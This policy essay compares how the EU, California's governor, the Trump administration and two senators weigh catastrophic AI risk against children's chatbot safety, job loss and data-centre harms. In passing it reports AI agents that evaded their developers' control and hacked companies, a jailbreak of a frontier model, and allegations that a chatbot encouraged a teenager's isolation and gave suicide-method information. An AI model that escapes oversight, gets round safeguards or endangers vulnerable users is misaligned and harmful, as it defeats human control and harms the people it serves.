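This explains most of the difference, but officials had some choice about what was ready. In a statement published by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs who led work on the safety chapter noted that they finished only nine months after the Commission appointed them. The Commission could have written its own specifications for high-risk systems when the standards fell behind. That would have been harder than writing the code, because the high-risk rules cover everything from exam scoring to surgical robots. Still, the code was a workable substitute for standards, and the Commission had none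 for the high-risk rules.

Industry pressure mattered too. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which announced national governments' approval, presents the omnibus as a step towards "a more competitive European Union". The omnibus was one of ten packages meant to simplify EU law, including others on farming, chemicals and defence. Banks welcomed the extra time (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*). But companies had asked for a delay to the Act's enforcement generally, so pressure alone does not explain why the model rules kept their date. This may be partly because the high-risk rules affect a great many European businesses, while the model rules affect a handful of mostly American developers. Those developers had also been under the duties since August 2025, and most had signed the code.

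Raposo, a legal scholar, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that Brussels, despite its talk of competitiveness, mostly just gave itself more time. Her criticism counts somewhat against the view that industry dictated the result, since companies still face most of the original duties, only later.

There is little evidence that lawmakers moved the dates to prioritise catastrophic risk. They gave reasons to do with standards, guidance and national authorities, and they had finished voting before the Hugging Face break-in became public. They also created a new ban on sexual deepfakes that took effect a year before the postponed rules, which suggests they had not decided that present harms could wait. The code is better evidence of a deliberate priority, because its drafters had a list of harms that ran from bioweapons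 to discrimination and decided which ones a company could leave out.

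## California, 2024–2026: frontier AI, children's chatbots and jobs before one governor

California's legislature passes many of its bills in the last weeks of a session, and the governor then has about a month to sign or veto them. Bills on catastrophic risk, children, jobs and data centres therefore reach him at about the same time. Gavin Newsom, a Democrat who leaves office in January 2027, can sign as many of them as he likes because he does not need floor time, but he risks political capital. Technology companies pay a large share of the state's taxes, and most observers expect him to run for president in 2028.

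The governor's choices are a fairly good test of which harms one politician will act on. But legislators often weaken a bill to avoid a veto, so some of the bargaining happens before he decides.

### The 2024 veto

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 aimed to prevent catastrophic harms from AI, including mass casualties and cyberattacks causing at least $500 million in damage. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, the threshold in Biden's order. Developers would have had to send their safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to switch off models they controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The attorney general could have held them liable if those models caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

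The state Assembly passed SB 1047 by 41 votes to 9, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. OpenAI and the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, according to Gluck (2024) in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*.

Newsom vetoed Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, which could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also said it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on evidence of how AI was developing.

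Neither of the first two objections is a strong reason to have no rule at all. If small models are dangerous too, the legislature could cover them. Judging AI by its use makes sense for hiring software, but a model that can help design a weapon is dangerous as soon as somebody can get hold of it. The blogger thezvi added in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the bill mostly asked developers to have a safety policy, publish it and follow it.

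The economic reason was probably more important. Newsom began his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024) thanked him and said the bill would have put the state's place as a hub of innovation at "tremendous risk". Three of the bill's supporters, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, used the same figure to argue against the veto. They wrote in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) that a veto in the state with so many of these companies was a setback for the whole world.

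### The children behind the chatbot bills

While Newsom's experts were working on a replacement, bereaved parents brought a different problem to the legislature. Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, was 14 when he died by suicide in Florida in February 2024. He had spent months talking to a chatbot on Character.AI, an app where people chat with invented characters. Garcia sued Character.AI and Google that October, alleging that Character.AI had designed the app in a way that made him emotionally dependent on it and had failed to protect him when he wrote about suicide. Both companies agreed to settle in January 2026. Garcia also campaigned for California's first law on companion chatbots.

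Adam Raine's parents allege in their complaint that he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in the autumn of 2024 and came to confide in it. They say it discouraged him from turning to his family and gave him information about suicide methods. They also say that OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of his messages about self-harm but that the company never ended the conversations. OpenAI denies that it caused his death and says the chatbot urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

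These are allegations, and a few lawsuits cannot show how often chatbots endanger children. But the lawsuits gave legislators a specific failure to correct and parents who could testify about it. A picture in Associated Press' *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026) shows Adam's mother, Maria Raine, sitting among the speakers and holding his photograph as Newsom signed a later set of child-safety bills in September 2026.

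### Two weeks in autumn 2025

Between 29 September and 13 October 2025, Newsom decided on bills covering all of these harms.

| Bill | Duty | Cost to industry | Main supporters | Outcome | Newsom's reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, frontier AI | Publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | Low: paperwork, with fines of up to $1 million per violation | AI safety groups, Anthropic | Signed | Protects the public while letting the industry grow |
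| SB 243, companion chatbots | Tell users they are talking to AI, remind children to take breaks, respond to talk of suicide | Moderate: new safeguards, and users can sue | Bereaved parents | Signed | Technology without guardrails can endanger children |
| AB 1064, children's chatbots | Keep companion chatbots from children if they could foreseeably encourage self-harm or sexual exchanges | High: some companies might have to exclude children | Common Sense Media and other child-safety groups | Vetoed | Might lead to a total ban for children |
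| SB 7, automated decisions at work | Tell workers about such systems, and have a person review dismissals | Moderate: notices and reviewers at many businesses | Unions | Vetoed | Notice rules too broad, covering harmless tools |
| AB 93, data-centre water | Report expected and actual water use | Low: reporting | Environmental groups | Vetoed | Effect on businesses and their customers unclear |

SB 53 covers the same broad danger as SB 1047 but requires much less of developers. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, a model must help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. Developers must explain how they manage these risks but do not need the state's approval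 to release a model. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened the bill after the technology industry lobbied against it.

The two chatbot bills make the most useful comparison, because Newsom decided on them within hours of each other and both concerned the same children. Tech Policy Press' *Newsom Sides With Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* describes them as duelling proposals and says he largely sided with technology groups. Those groups had already won changes to AB 1064, the bill he vetoed. The California Legislature's *Governor's Veto AB 1064* (2025) records that the state Senate removed several provisions opponents disliked and limited the bill to companion chatbots that might behave in the most harmful ways.

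Newsom wrote that he supported the aim of AB 1064 but feared it would keep children off chatbots altogether. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the bill, replied in Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) that educational and other safe tools would still have been legal. Newsom's concern was reasonable, because a company can make a language model less likely to encourage self-harm but can hardly promise that it never will. A cautious company might have excluded everyone under 18 rather than risk a penalty of $25,000 per violation. But Bauer-Kahan could answer that a companion app that cannot meet this standard should not be available to children.

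Technology companies and their coalitions spent at least $2.5 million in six months lobbying against the state's AI measures, according to an advocacy group quoted in WIND-AM's *California governor vetoes bill to restrict kids' access to AI chatbots*. The Los Angeles Times' *State rejects AI safety laws as firms threaten exit* (2025) reports that industry groups also ran social media advertisements urging people to ask Newsom for a veto.

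Newsom vetoed water-use reporting for data centres even though it would cost about as little as the paperwork in SB 53, so cost does not explain the veto. He did sign SB 57, which has the state's utilities regulator study whether data centres push electricity costs onto other customers. An earlier version of the bill would have created special electricity rates for data centres.

### From the ballot to a law named after Adam Raine

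Bauer-Kahan promised to bring her bill back. Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns on children and technology, proposed a similar measure for the November 2026 ballot, where Newsom could not veto it. OpenAI filed a rival measure, and in January 2026 the two organisations merged their proposals. The legislature put many of the same protections into SB 1119, or "Adam's Law", which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026.

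Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026) lists the requirements. Companion chatbots must by default limit children to one hour of continuous use and two hours a day. Parents can change these limits or block a child under 16 altogether. Companies must assess the risks to children, submit to independent audits and stop their chatbots from encouraging children to rely on them for emotional support. Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026) reports that companies must also alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, and may be liable if they do not.

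OpenAI supported the law, which is much more demanding than SB 243. The company had reason to compromise, since Adam Raine's parents were suing it and a ballot measure could have been harder to amend. SB 1119 also leaves children's chatbots on the market, so Newsom's objection to AB 1064 does not apply to it. A proposed federal law, the GUARD Act, would instead ban AI companions for minors.

Shekhovtsova (2026), in *California is reshaping online access in the name of child safety*, objects that the state added new restrictions before it had enough data to tell whether the earlier ones worked. SB 243 had been in force for only eight months. The objection is fair for the time limits, since nobody knows whether two hours a day is safer than three. It is less persuasive for alerting parents to a threat of suicide, because children could die while the state waits for several years of data.

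### Unions win most of what they asked for

In 2026 California's unions asked for nine AI bills and told Governor Newsom that his decisions would affect their support if he ran for president. Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that he signed seven and vetoed two that would have protected health-care workers. Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls for Kaiser Permanente, told Johnson that software meant to score her empathy had trouble with her hoarse voice. She called the new laws a big win despite the vetoes.

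One of them, SB 947, stops employers from relying only on AI to discipline or dismiss people, a rule that was also in SB 7. Another, SB 951, makes employers disclose when AI has caused a mass layoff. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) lists both among the bills Newsom signed on 30 September, his last day to act. Other laws he signed that day limit workplace surveillance.

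These measures give the state information, but none of them stops a company from replacing staff with software or pays people who lose their jobs. In May Newsom had ordered a review of California's layoff-notice law and twice-yearly reporting by employers on AI's role in hiring, according to Reed Smith's *What’s new in California’s response to AI workforce disruption*. Biden's economists had to guess at AI's effects from descriptions of occupations. California may at least learn which layoffs employers attribute to AI, though companies could blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or avoid mentioning it.

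Newsom also signed laws in September to help people who live near data centres (Lost Coast Outpost, *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases*, 2026). By the end of the month he had approved measures on each of the slower harms.

### The kill switch comes back

Newsom acted on frontier AI in the same weeks. On 9 September he signed SB 813, which sets criteria for organisations that check whether AI systems are safe, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). On his last day for signing bills, Newsom also approved a law requiring companies that sell synthetic genes to verify their customers and check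 their orders. This makes it harder to build a biological weapon, whether or not AI helped design it.

On 18 September he went much further in the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). He gave state officials two months to advise him on four changes to the law:

- putting independent auditors inside the laboratories of large frontier developers
- having outsiders verify the safety documents that developers must already file
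- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models and testing regularly that it works
- making companies report more kinds of loss of control

This revived parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*).

He attributed the change to that year's events. People had apparently tried to use AI to create biological weapons, and AI agents had defeated security measures and hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. He gave no date for AGI. A shutdown requirement had also become easier for companies to accept. Curi (2026), in *2028 Democrats like Newsom and Pritzker lean in on AI safety*, notes that frontier developers were already working towards a shutdown switch. She also describes California as largely aligned with the companies it regulates.

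The experts' recommendations, published in November, were stricter than that description suggests. They would let state officials order an emergency shutdown if a developer refused to contain a dangerous system. Companies would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical incident, and would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) also proposes a power to cap recursive self-improvement. Few governments have suggested a measure aimed so directly at the process people with short timelines fear most.

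The experts also want the state to license auditors and to consider choosing which auditor checks which company. A company that picks its own auditor can replace one who finds too many problems. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the developers that give them access.

These are still proposals. Legislators can introduce bills when they return on 7 December, and Xavier Becerra, who won the election to succeed Newsom, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. Newsom's order also brought forward the work on auditors, but the responsible agency has until May 2027 to publish its criteria for them and until December 2027 to set up the register. KQED's *California's New Online Child Safety Laws Will Soon Take Effect* (2026) reports that many of the children's protections begin on 1 January.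 A 48-hour reporting rule could start almost at once, but the auditing system might not be ready in time if the AI Futures Project is right that AI could replace a laboratory's researchers during 2027.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, but it gives them only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California's deadline would be shorter than New York's if the legislature adopts the 48-hour limit.

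Illinois's SB 315 adds a mandatory annual independent audit for large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Curi reports that companies write their own safety frameworks and a third party assesses whether they follow them, so a company with a weak framework could pass. A bill in Massachusetts would instead have outsiders evaluate the models themselves every four months. Anthropic backed that bill, while OpenAI preferred a narrower one.

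All three states' laws depend on the federal government leaving them in place. In December 2025, before Illinois had passed its law, California Governor Gavin Newsom complained in *Trump's AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (2025) that Trump's order threatened state laws, including California's on frontier AI and child safety.

### What predicts a signature

The kind of harm a bill addressed was a poor predictor of whether Newsom signed it. He vetoed one major bill on frontier AI and signed another a year later, and he signed and vetoed bills on children's chatbots on the same day. Bills to protect workers fared worst until 2026, when unions won most of what they wanted. Newsom never had to reject a bill on one harm in order to sign a bill on another, so there is little sign that one harm crowded out another in his decisions. That could still happen in the agencies that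 have to carry out so many laws at once.

How much a bill required explains the outcomes better. SB 53 became law and required less than SB 1047, which was vetoed, and the same was true of SB 243 and the vetoed AB 1064. There are exceptions, since the water bill failed despite requiring little and Adam's Law passed despite being demanding.

Opposition from the companies a bill would regulate seems to matter most. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and supported both the auditing bills and Adam's Law. Opposition from others counted for less. Newsom rejected the Business Software Alliance's objections on audits and a request from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, to veto limits on social media for under-16s. The effects of cost and opposition are hard to separate, because companies usually fight whatever costs them most. OpenAI's support for an expensive children's law suggests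 that companies also consider what they might face otherwise, such as a stricter ballot measure or a court verdict.

The workers' bills needed a different kind of pressure. There is no sign that employers' opposition to the rule on automated dismissals softened between 2025 and 2026, but the unions had found something that Newsom wanted. Organised support can therefore offset organised opposition. This puts measures against catastrophic risk at a disadvantage, because they have fewer voters behind them and have depended more on the companies' consent and on the hacking incidents of 2026.

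Newsom has not explained his decisions consistently. *California's AI Contradiction*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, contrasts his demand for evidence in 2024 with an order he signed 18 months later on how the state buys AI. R Street argues that the order set strict standards without such evidence. His move towards a kill switch is easier to defend, because by September 2026 AI agents had escaped their developers' control. He signed SB 53 before those incidents but asked for advice on a kill switch only after them. The proposed cap on recursive self-improvement would address a danger that has not yet arrived, and he will leave that decision to Becerra.

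## The Trump administration, 2025–2026: child-safety exemptions and frontier testing

The Trump administration puts economic growth and competition with China ahead of regulating AI. This makes it a useful comparison, because such a government makes exceptions only for harms that attract a lot of concern. The White House made its first exceptions for children and household electricity bills, then added cyber attacks in spring 2026 after an AI model proved very good at finding flaws in software.

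### The December 2025 order

Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on 11 December 2025. He wrote that the United States was in a race with its adversaries, and that American AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" to win it.

Trump wanted to limit state regulation of AI. He gave the Attorney General 30 days to set up a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department 90 days to identify "onerous" ones. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money.

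Trump also told two of his advisers to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state laws. The draft could not override state laws on "child safety protections", on "AI compute and data center infrastructure" (apart from general permitting reforms), or on how states buy and use AI. The advisers could exempt other topics, but the order itself did not exempt laws on worker protection or frontier models.

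These exemptions are weaker than they look because they apply only to the draft law. The task force could still sue over a child-safety law that the Attorney General thought unlawful, so Newsom had grounds to complain that the order threatened California's child-safety laws. The exemptions also required the federal government only to leave certain state laws alone.

### What the White House asked Congress to do

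The White House (2026) published its National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence on 20 March, and it begins with recommendations on protecting children. The White House asked Congress to require age checks, parental controls over screen time and privacy, and measures to reduce the risks of "sexual exploitation and self-harm" on AI services that minors are likely to use. It also asked Congress to avoid "open-ended liability", and doing so might limit lawsuits like the one Adam Raine's parents brought against OpenAI.

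Officials asked Congress to make sure that households "do not experience increased electricity costs" because of data centres. The administration had announced a commitment on those costs on 5 March, according to a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee. Officials also wanted faster permits so that developers could generate their own power. The framework does not cover data centres' water use or emissions.

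| Subject | December 2025 order | March 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Children | Draft law must spare state child-safety laws | New federal duties on AI services; states keep general child-protection laws |
| Data centres | Draft law must spare most state rules on them | No rise in household bills; faster permits; states keep zoning laws |
| Workers | No exemption | Training and research through "non-regulatory methods" |
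| Frontier risk | No exemption | Security agencies learn what models can do; states may not regulate AI development |

Workers would get AI training through existing programmes, and the government would do more research on how AI changes their tasks. Biden had at least asked officials to suggest new laws that could help people who lost their jobs.

Officials wanted security agencies to have "sufficient technical capacity" to understand what frontier models could do and to plan for any dangers. They opposed a new federal rulemaking body for AI and thought states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development". If Congress followed this advice, it would probably override California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act without replacing them with comparable federal duties.

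The March framework also protects fewer state laws than the December order did. The December exemption covered child-safety laws in general, but in March officials promised to spare "generally applicable" laws, such as bans on child sexual abuse material. A law written specifically for companion chatbots, such as Adam's Law in California, might not qualify. Officials also opposed state rules that unduly burden using AI for anything that would be lawful without it. Employers could use that principle to challenge California's limits on automated dismissals.

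The administration probably favoured child safety and electricity bills because voters in both parties care about them. Veronica Irwin, writing in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, called child safety a "MAGA-friendly topic" and saw a risk in its popularity. If Congress passed a weak chatbot law, politicians could say they had acted on AI, and the law could crowd out action on job loss and existential risk. But within months the White House was intervening on frontier models, and Congress had still not passed a chatbot law.

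### Mythos and the first controls

According to *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau and Frame, 2026), Anthropic briefed senior officials in April 2026 on Mythos, a frontier model that could reportedly find and exploit weaknesses in software. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that an early version, Mythos Preview, identified more than 10,000 critical flaws in open-source software in one month. Attackers can use such a model to find flaws before programmers have used it to fix them.

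The White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Mythos. Officials feared that the wrong people would gain access to its hacking ability, and that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both the government and more customers. According to Transformer, officials had no specific legal authority to block the model and no threshold for deciding when to do so. Anthropic could have refused, but that would have worsened its relationship with a government it was already quarrelling with. Dean Ball called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

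In May, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed AI Safety Institute, early access to unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic have had similar agreements since 2024. The institute, created under Biden, has therefore proved useful to the Trump administration, as Ben Buchanan had hoped.

The White House also drafted an order under which companies could volunteer to give the government access to their models for up to 90 days before public release. Trump postponed the signing on 21 May, saying he did not "want to do anything to get in the way" of America's lead over China. Lau and Frame cite a report that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had opposed the draft. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, writes that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had reportedly called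 Trump as well. But Trump was also under pressure from conservatives to go further. A group of 62 religious leaders, academics, policymakers and heads of conservative non-profits asked him to require government approval before companies release frontier models.

### The June order and what followed

Trump signed a narrower order on 2 June. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presented it as a way to strengthen cybersecurity and keep the country's lead in AI. The full text is in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

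The order gave officials 30 days to prioritise the defence of government computer systems and to set up a clearinghouse where agencies and companies would coordinate the search for software flaws and the release of fixes. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) was to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including frontier models where appropriate.

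Officials had 60 days to design the testing of frontier models, which works in three steps:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities and set a threshold.
2. The director of the NSA decides which models cross the threshold, after consulting other officials.
3. Developers can volunteer to give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before they release them to "trusted partners", whom they and the government choose together.

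The signed order cuts the draft's 90 days to 30, but this weakens the draft less than it appears to. The 90 days would have ended with a model's public release, while the 30 days end with its release to trusted partners, and the public release might come later.

Trump ruled out using this part of the order to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". That promise did not cover export controls, which the Commerce Department used on 12 June to make Anthropic cut off foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had reportedly told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) in Fable 5. Officials had first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily, but Dario Amodei refused, arguing that a "narrow potential jailbreak" did not justify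 withdrawing them.

Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. On 26 June the department let about 100 vetted American companies, along with federal agencies and national laboratories, use Mythos 5 again. The department lifted the remaining controls four days later but reserved the right to reconsider. Also on 26 June, at the administration's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to customers the White House had vetted. The administration had intervened far more forcefully than California can under SB 53, one of the state laws it wanted to override.

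CISA gave civilian agencies 72 hours to fix the most dangerous software flaws. The deadline applies only if outsiders can reach the flaw from the internet, attackers are already exploiting it and can automate the attack, and a successful attack would give them control of the system. The rule does not address flaws that an AI model has found but nobody has yet exploited.

The White House finished designing its voluntary testing framework by the 1 August deadline but would not disclose what was in it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). It had still not published the design by 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

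### Jim Banks and self-improving AI

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wanted the government to look beyond hacking. In his first letter, which his office published in *Senator Banks calls for strong AI oversight* (2026), dated 13 May, he asked how officials would assess models for loss of control and for the ability to automate AI research. He also asked what would happen if a company stopped sharing information for financial or political reasons, a question whose importance became clear with Amodei's refusal a month later.

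Banks thought the most important threshold might be AI that outperforms people at developing more powerful AI. He wanted America to reach it before China, but doubted that anybody knew how to control such systems. Testing would help with both concerns, because officials need to know how close American laboratories are to the threshold whether they want to beat China or prevent an accident.

Three days after Trump signed the June order, Bloomberg Law's *AI Oversight Should Keep Up With Latest Models, GOP Senator Says* (2026) reported another letter from Banks. He supported the order but urged agencies to consider in any voluntary testing that AI might become able to improve itself without human help. Biden's 2024 memorandum had already directed the AI Safety Institute to test for a similar capability. Trump replaced that memorandum in June with one that directs military and intelligence agencies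 to adopt AI faster.

After the summer's hacking incidents, Banks wrote to Bessent about unreleased models that companies use internally. The model that broke into Hugging Face was one of them, and OpenAI took several days to realise that its own agent was responsible. *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) calls this gap in oversight the "undisclosed models loophole", a phrase from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. Banks asked when companies expected their models to speed up AI research substantially, and whether a "FINRA for AI" could oversee them. FINRA is the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under government supervision.

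Banks had found a serious weakness in the June order. Developers can ask the government to assess a model still in development, but the 30-day access period depends on a planned release. A company that keeps its best model to itself and uses it to build the next one might never plan a release. Recursive self-improvement could begin this way, so a test held only before release could come too late. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, asked in July for rules that would also make companies disclose what their internal models can do.

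### Why cyber risk moved first

Officials could see evidence of the danger from hacking, because Mythos had found thousands of real flaws. Bessent also feared a biological attack, though this was still a prediction. He told the Wall Street Journal that the "ultimate threat" was somebody using AI and biological data to produce something "10 times worse than Covid". Yet the benchmark in the June order covers only hacking.

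Cyber defence also had agencies ready to do the work. The NSA could run classified tests, and CISA could order civilian agencies to fix their systems. Much of the June order deals with the government's own computers, which Trump can order secured without any company's consent. The order needed no vote in Congress, and officials acted on it within weeks. Trump could not create new legal duties for chatbot companies by executive order. The House passed a children's online safety bill, the KIDS Act, by 267 votes to 117 in late June, but it still had to pass the Senate. The Labor Department could work on job loss, but the evidence was disputed and serious help would have required money from Congress.

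Fear that AGI will arrive soon explains less of the administration's policy. Neither order forecasts when AGI will arrive. In December Trump wrote that the country was still in "the earliest days of this technological revolution", and in September 2026 he called safety warnings a "hoax". Still, deadlines of 30 and 60 days are consistent with officials expecting danger soon.

The administration's treatment of the agencies fits this explanation only in part. It had proposed cutting the budget of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, by more than 40%, according to a column in The Progressive. Congress largely rejected the administration's proposed cuts to science and technology in its 2026 spending package, as Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) report in *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. In January, when members of Congress raised mass firings at the institute,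 Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, defended the firings as "a very appropriate look" at how such organisations work, according to Scientific American's *The White House Wants an AI Fast Lane*.

In May, after the Mythos briefing, CISA still had no permanent director. The Department of Homeland Security had also suspended funding for a centre that shares information about cyber threats with state and local governments. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer complained about both, according to Lau and Frame. A month later Trump asked CISA to help local utilities and rural hospitals, which such a centre could have helped.

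Existing agencies therefore explain how the administration could move quickly, but not why it wanted to. It had been willing to shrink some of them until Mythos made them useful. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, made a similar point in his *Warner Statement on Trump’s AI Executive Order* (2026), saying the administration was redoing something it had "hastily dismantled in its first year."

The White House also reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its test results. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected that outside researchers and businesses used the findings, including those on security weaknesses in Chinese models (Budd, 2026). He supported the NSA's new role but wanted CAISI to keep working alongside it. Some tests need to stay secret, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into a power station would help attackers, but that does not justify withholding every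 result.

### Discretion or law

The administration mainly argues that wider rules would slow American companies while China catches up. Kratsios told the House subcommittee that making entrepreneurs follow "50 different sets of AI rules" was bad for innovation. Trump added in the December order that start-ups would find this hardest and that some states were forcing companies to build ideological bias into their models. In a social media post quoted in King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, the White House denied that it was overseeing AI models and said that doing so would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Taxpayer Watchdog Responds to New AI Executive Order* (2026) noted that the June order avoided the kind of "heavy-handed" approval that new medicines need.

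Kratsios's point is a good reason to prefer one national law to 50 state laws, but it doesn't justify having no law at all. Removing the frontier laws in California and New York would do little for start-ups, because those laws put their main duties on large developers. The concern about China is more serious, since a compulsory approval process could delay every new American model.

Five Democratic senators used that concern to criticise the administration. In a letter of 3 August published by the U.S. Senate (2026), they called its approach "ad hoc and unpredictable" and argued that customers who might lose an American model overnight would start planning to use Chinese ones. They noted that the share price of a Chinese laboratory on a US trade blacklist roughly doubled after Anthropic switched off its models, and that Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model to investigate the break-in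 because American models refused to help.

Neither example proves much, because investors may have had other reasons to buy the shares, and Hugging Face's problem was the models' refusals rather than a government ban. But the 18 days without Fable 5 hurt some users. Legion LegalTech, a legal software company with developers in Canada, sued the government over what it called "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm.

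Ball, who was about to join OpenAI, said that the government's requirements "change constantly and are always a secret, even to the administration itself". Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who had co-written a draft federal law, the Great American AI Act, complained that officials were deciding "company by company" who could use the newest models. Amodei wanted compulsory testing by third parties and wanted the government to be able to block dangerous releases. He had an obvious interest in clearer rules because he had just lost access to two products, but he had made the proposal before the ban.

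The June order leaves much of this discretion in place. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. The federation also found no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner, even though that status gives a company early access to the most powerful models. It suggested that federally funded research centres check the tests, since these centres already hold security clearances and do not depend on AI companies for money.

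The best argument for discretion is that it lets officials act quickly. If a jailbreak had let attackers use Mythos 5 against hospitals, a government that had to wait for Congress would have acted too late. The five senators accepted that officials might have been responding to a real danger, and they did not ask for Congress to approve each decision. They wanted a law that set public standards, including for emergencies, and asked what notice and right of appeal companies would have. Officials could still act within hours under such a law but would have to justify their decisions afterwards.

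A law would also be harder to undo than the voluntary tests, which the next president could end as quickly as Trump ended Biden's reporting requirements.

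## Sanders and Hawley: two senators who pursue both kinds of harm

Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent from Vermont, and Josh Hawley, a conservative Republican from Missouri, both want Congress to act on catastrophic AI risk and on slower social harms. A senator cannot sign an executive order or veto a bill, so their proposals show what they want to do rather than what they could get done. Sanders has put most of his demands into two very large bills, while Hawley has written a separate bill for each problem, with Democratic co-sponsors.

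### Sanders begins with jobs

In a 2025 report, Sanders estimated that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years, including 47% of truck drivers' jobs, 64% of accountants' and 89% of fast-food workers'. He repeated the 100 million figure in a Senate speech in February 2026. He also cited the payroll study *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*.

The evidence for losses on that scale is weak. One hundred million is more than half of all American jobs, but an MIT study cited by The Independent estimated that AI could replace a little over 11%. Fast-food work is mostly physical, so replacing nine in ten of those workers would require cheap robots as well as better software. The economists behind the payroll study have found no economy-wide job losses so far.

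### What a freeze on data centres would achieve

Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate on 25 March. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, announced it with him. The bill would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passes laws that do all of the following:

- make the federal government approve AI products before release, so that they do not threaten working families, civil rights or "the future of humanity"
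- prevent AI from displacing workers, and share AI companies' wealth with the public
- keep new data centres from raising electricity bills, worsening climate change or harming the environment
- let nearby communities reject a data centre
- deny data centres public subsidies and make them create union jobs

Congress would also have to expressly end the freeze. The freeze would cover any site that develops or runs AI models at scale, and any site above 20 megawatts with the dense racks or liquid cooling that AI chips need. While it lasted, the Energy Department would publish quarterly reports on each data centre's water use, emissions, noise and wages.

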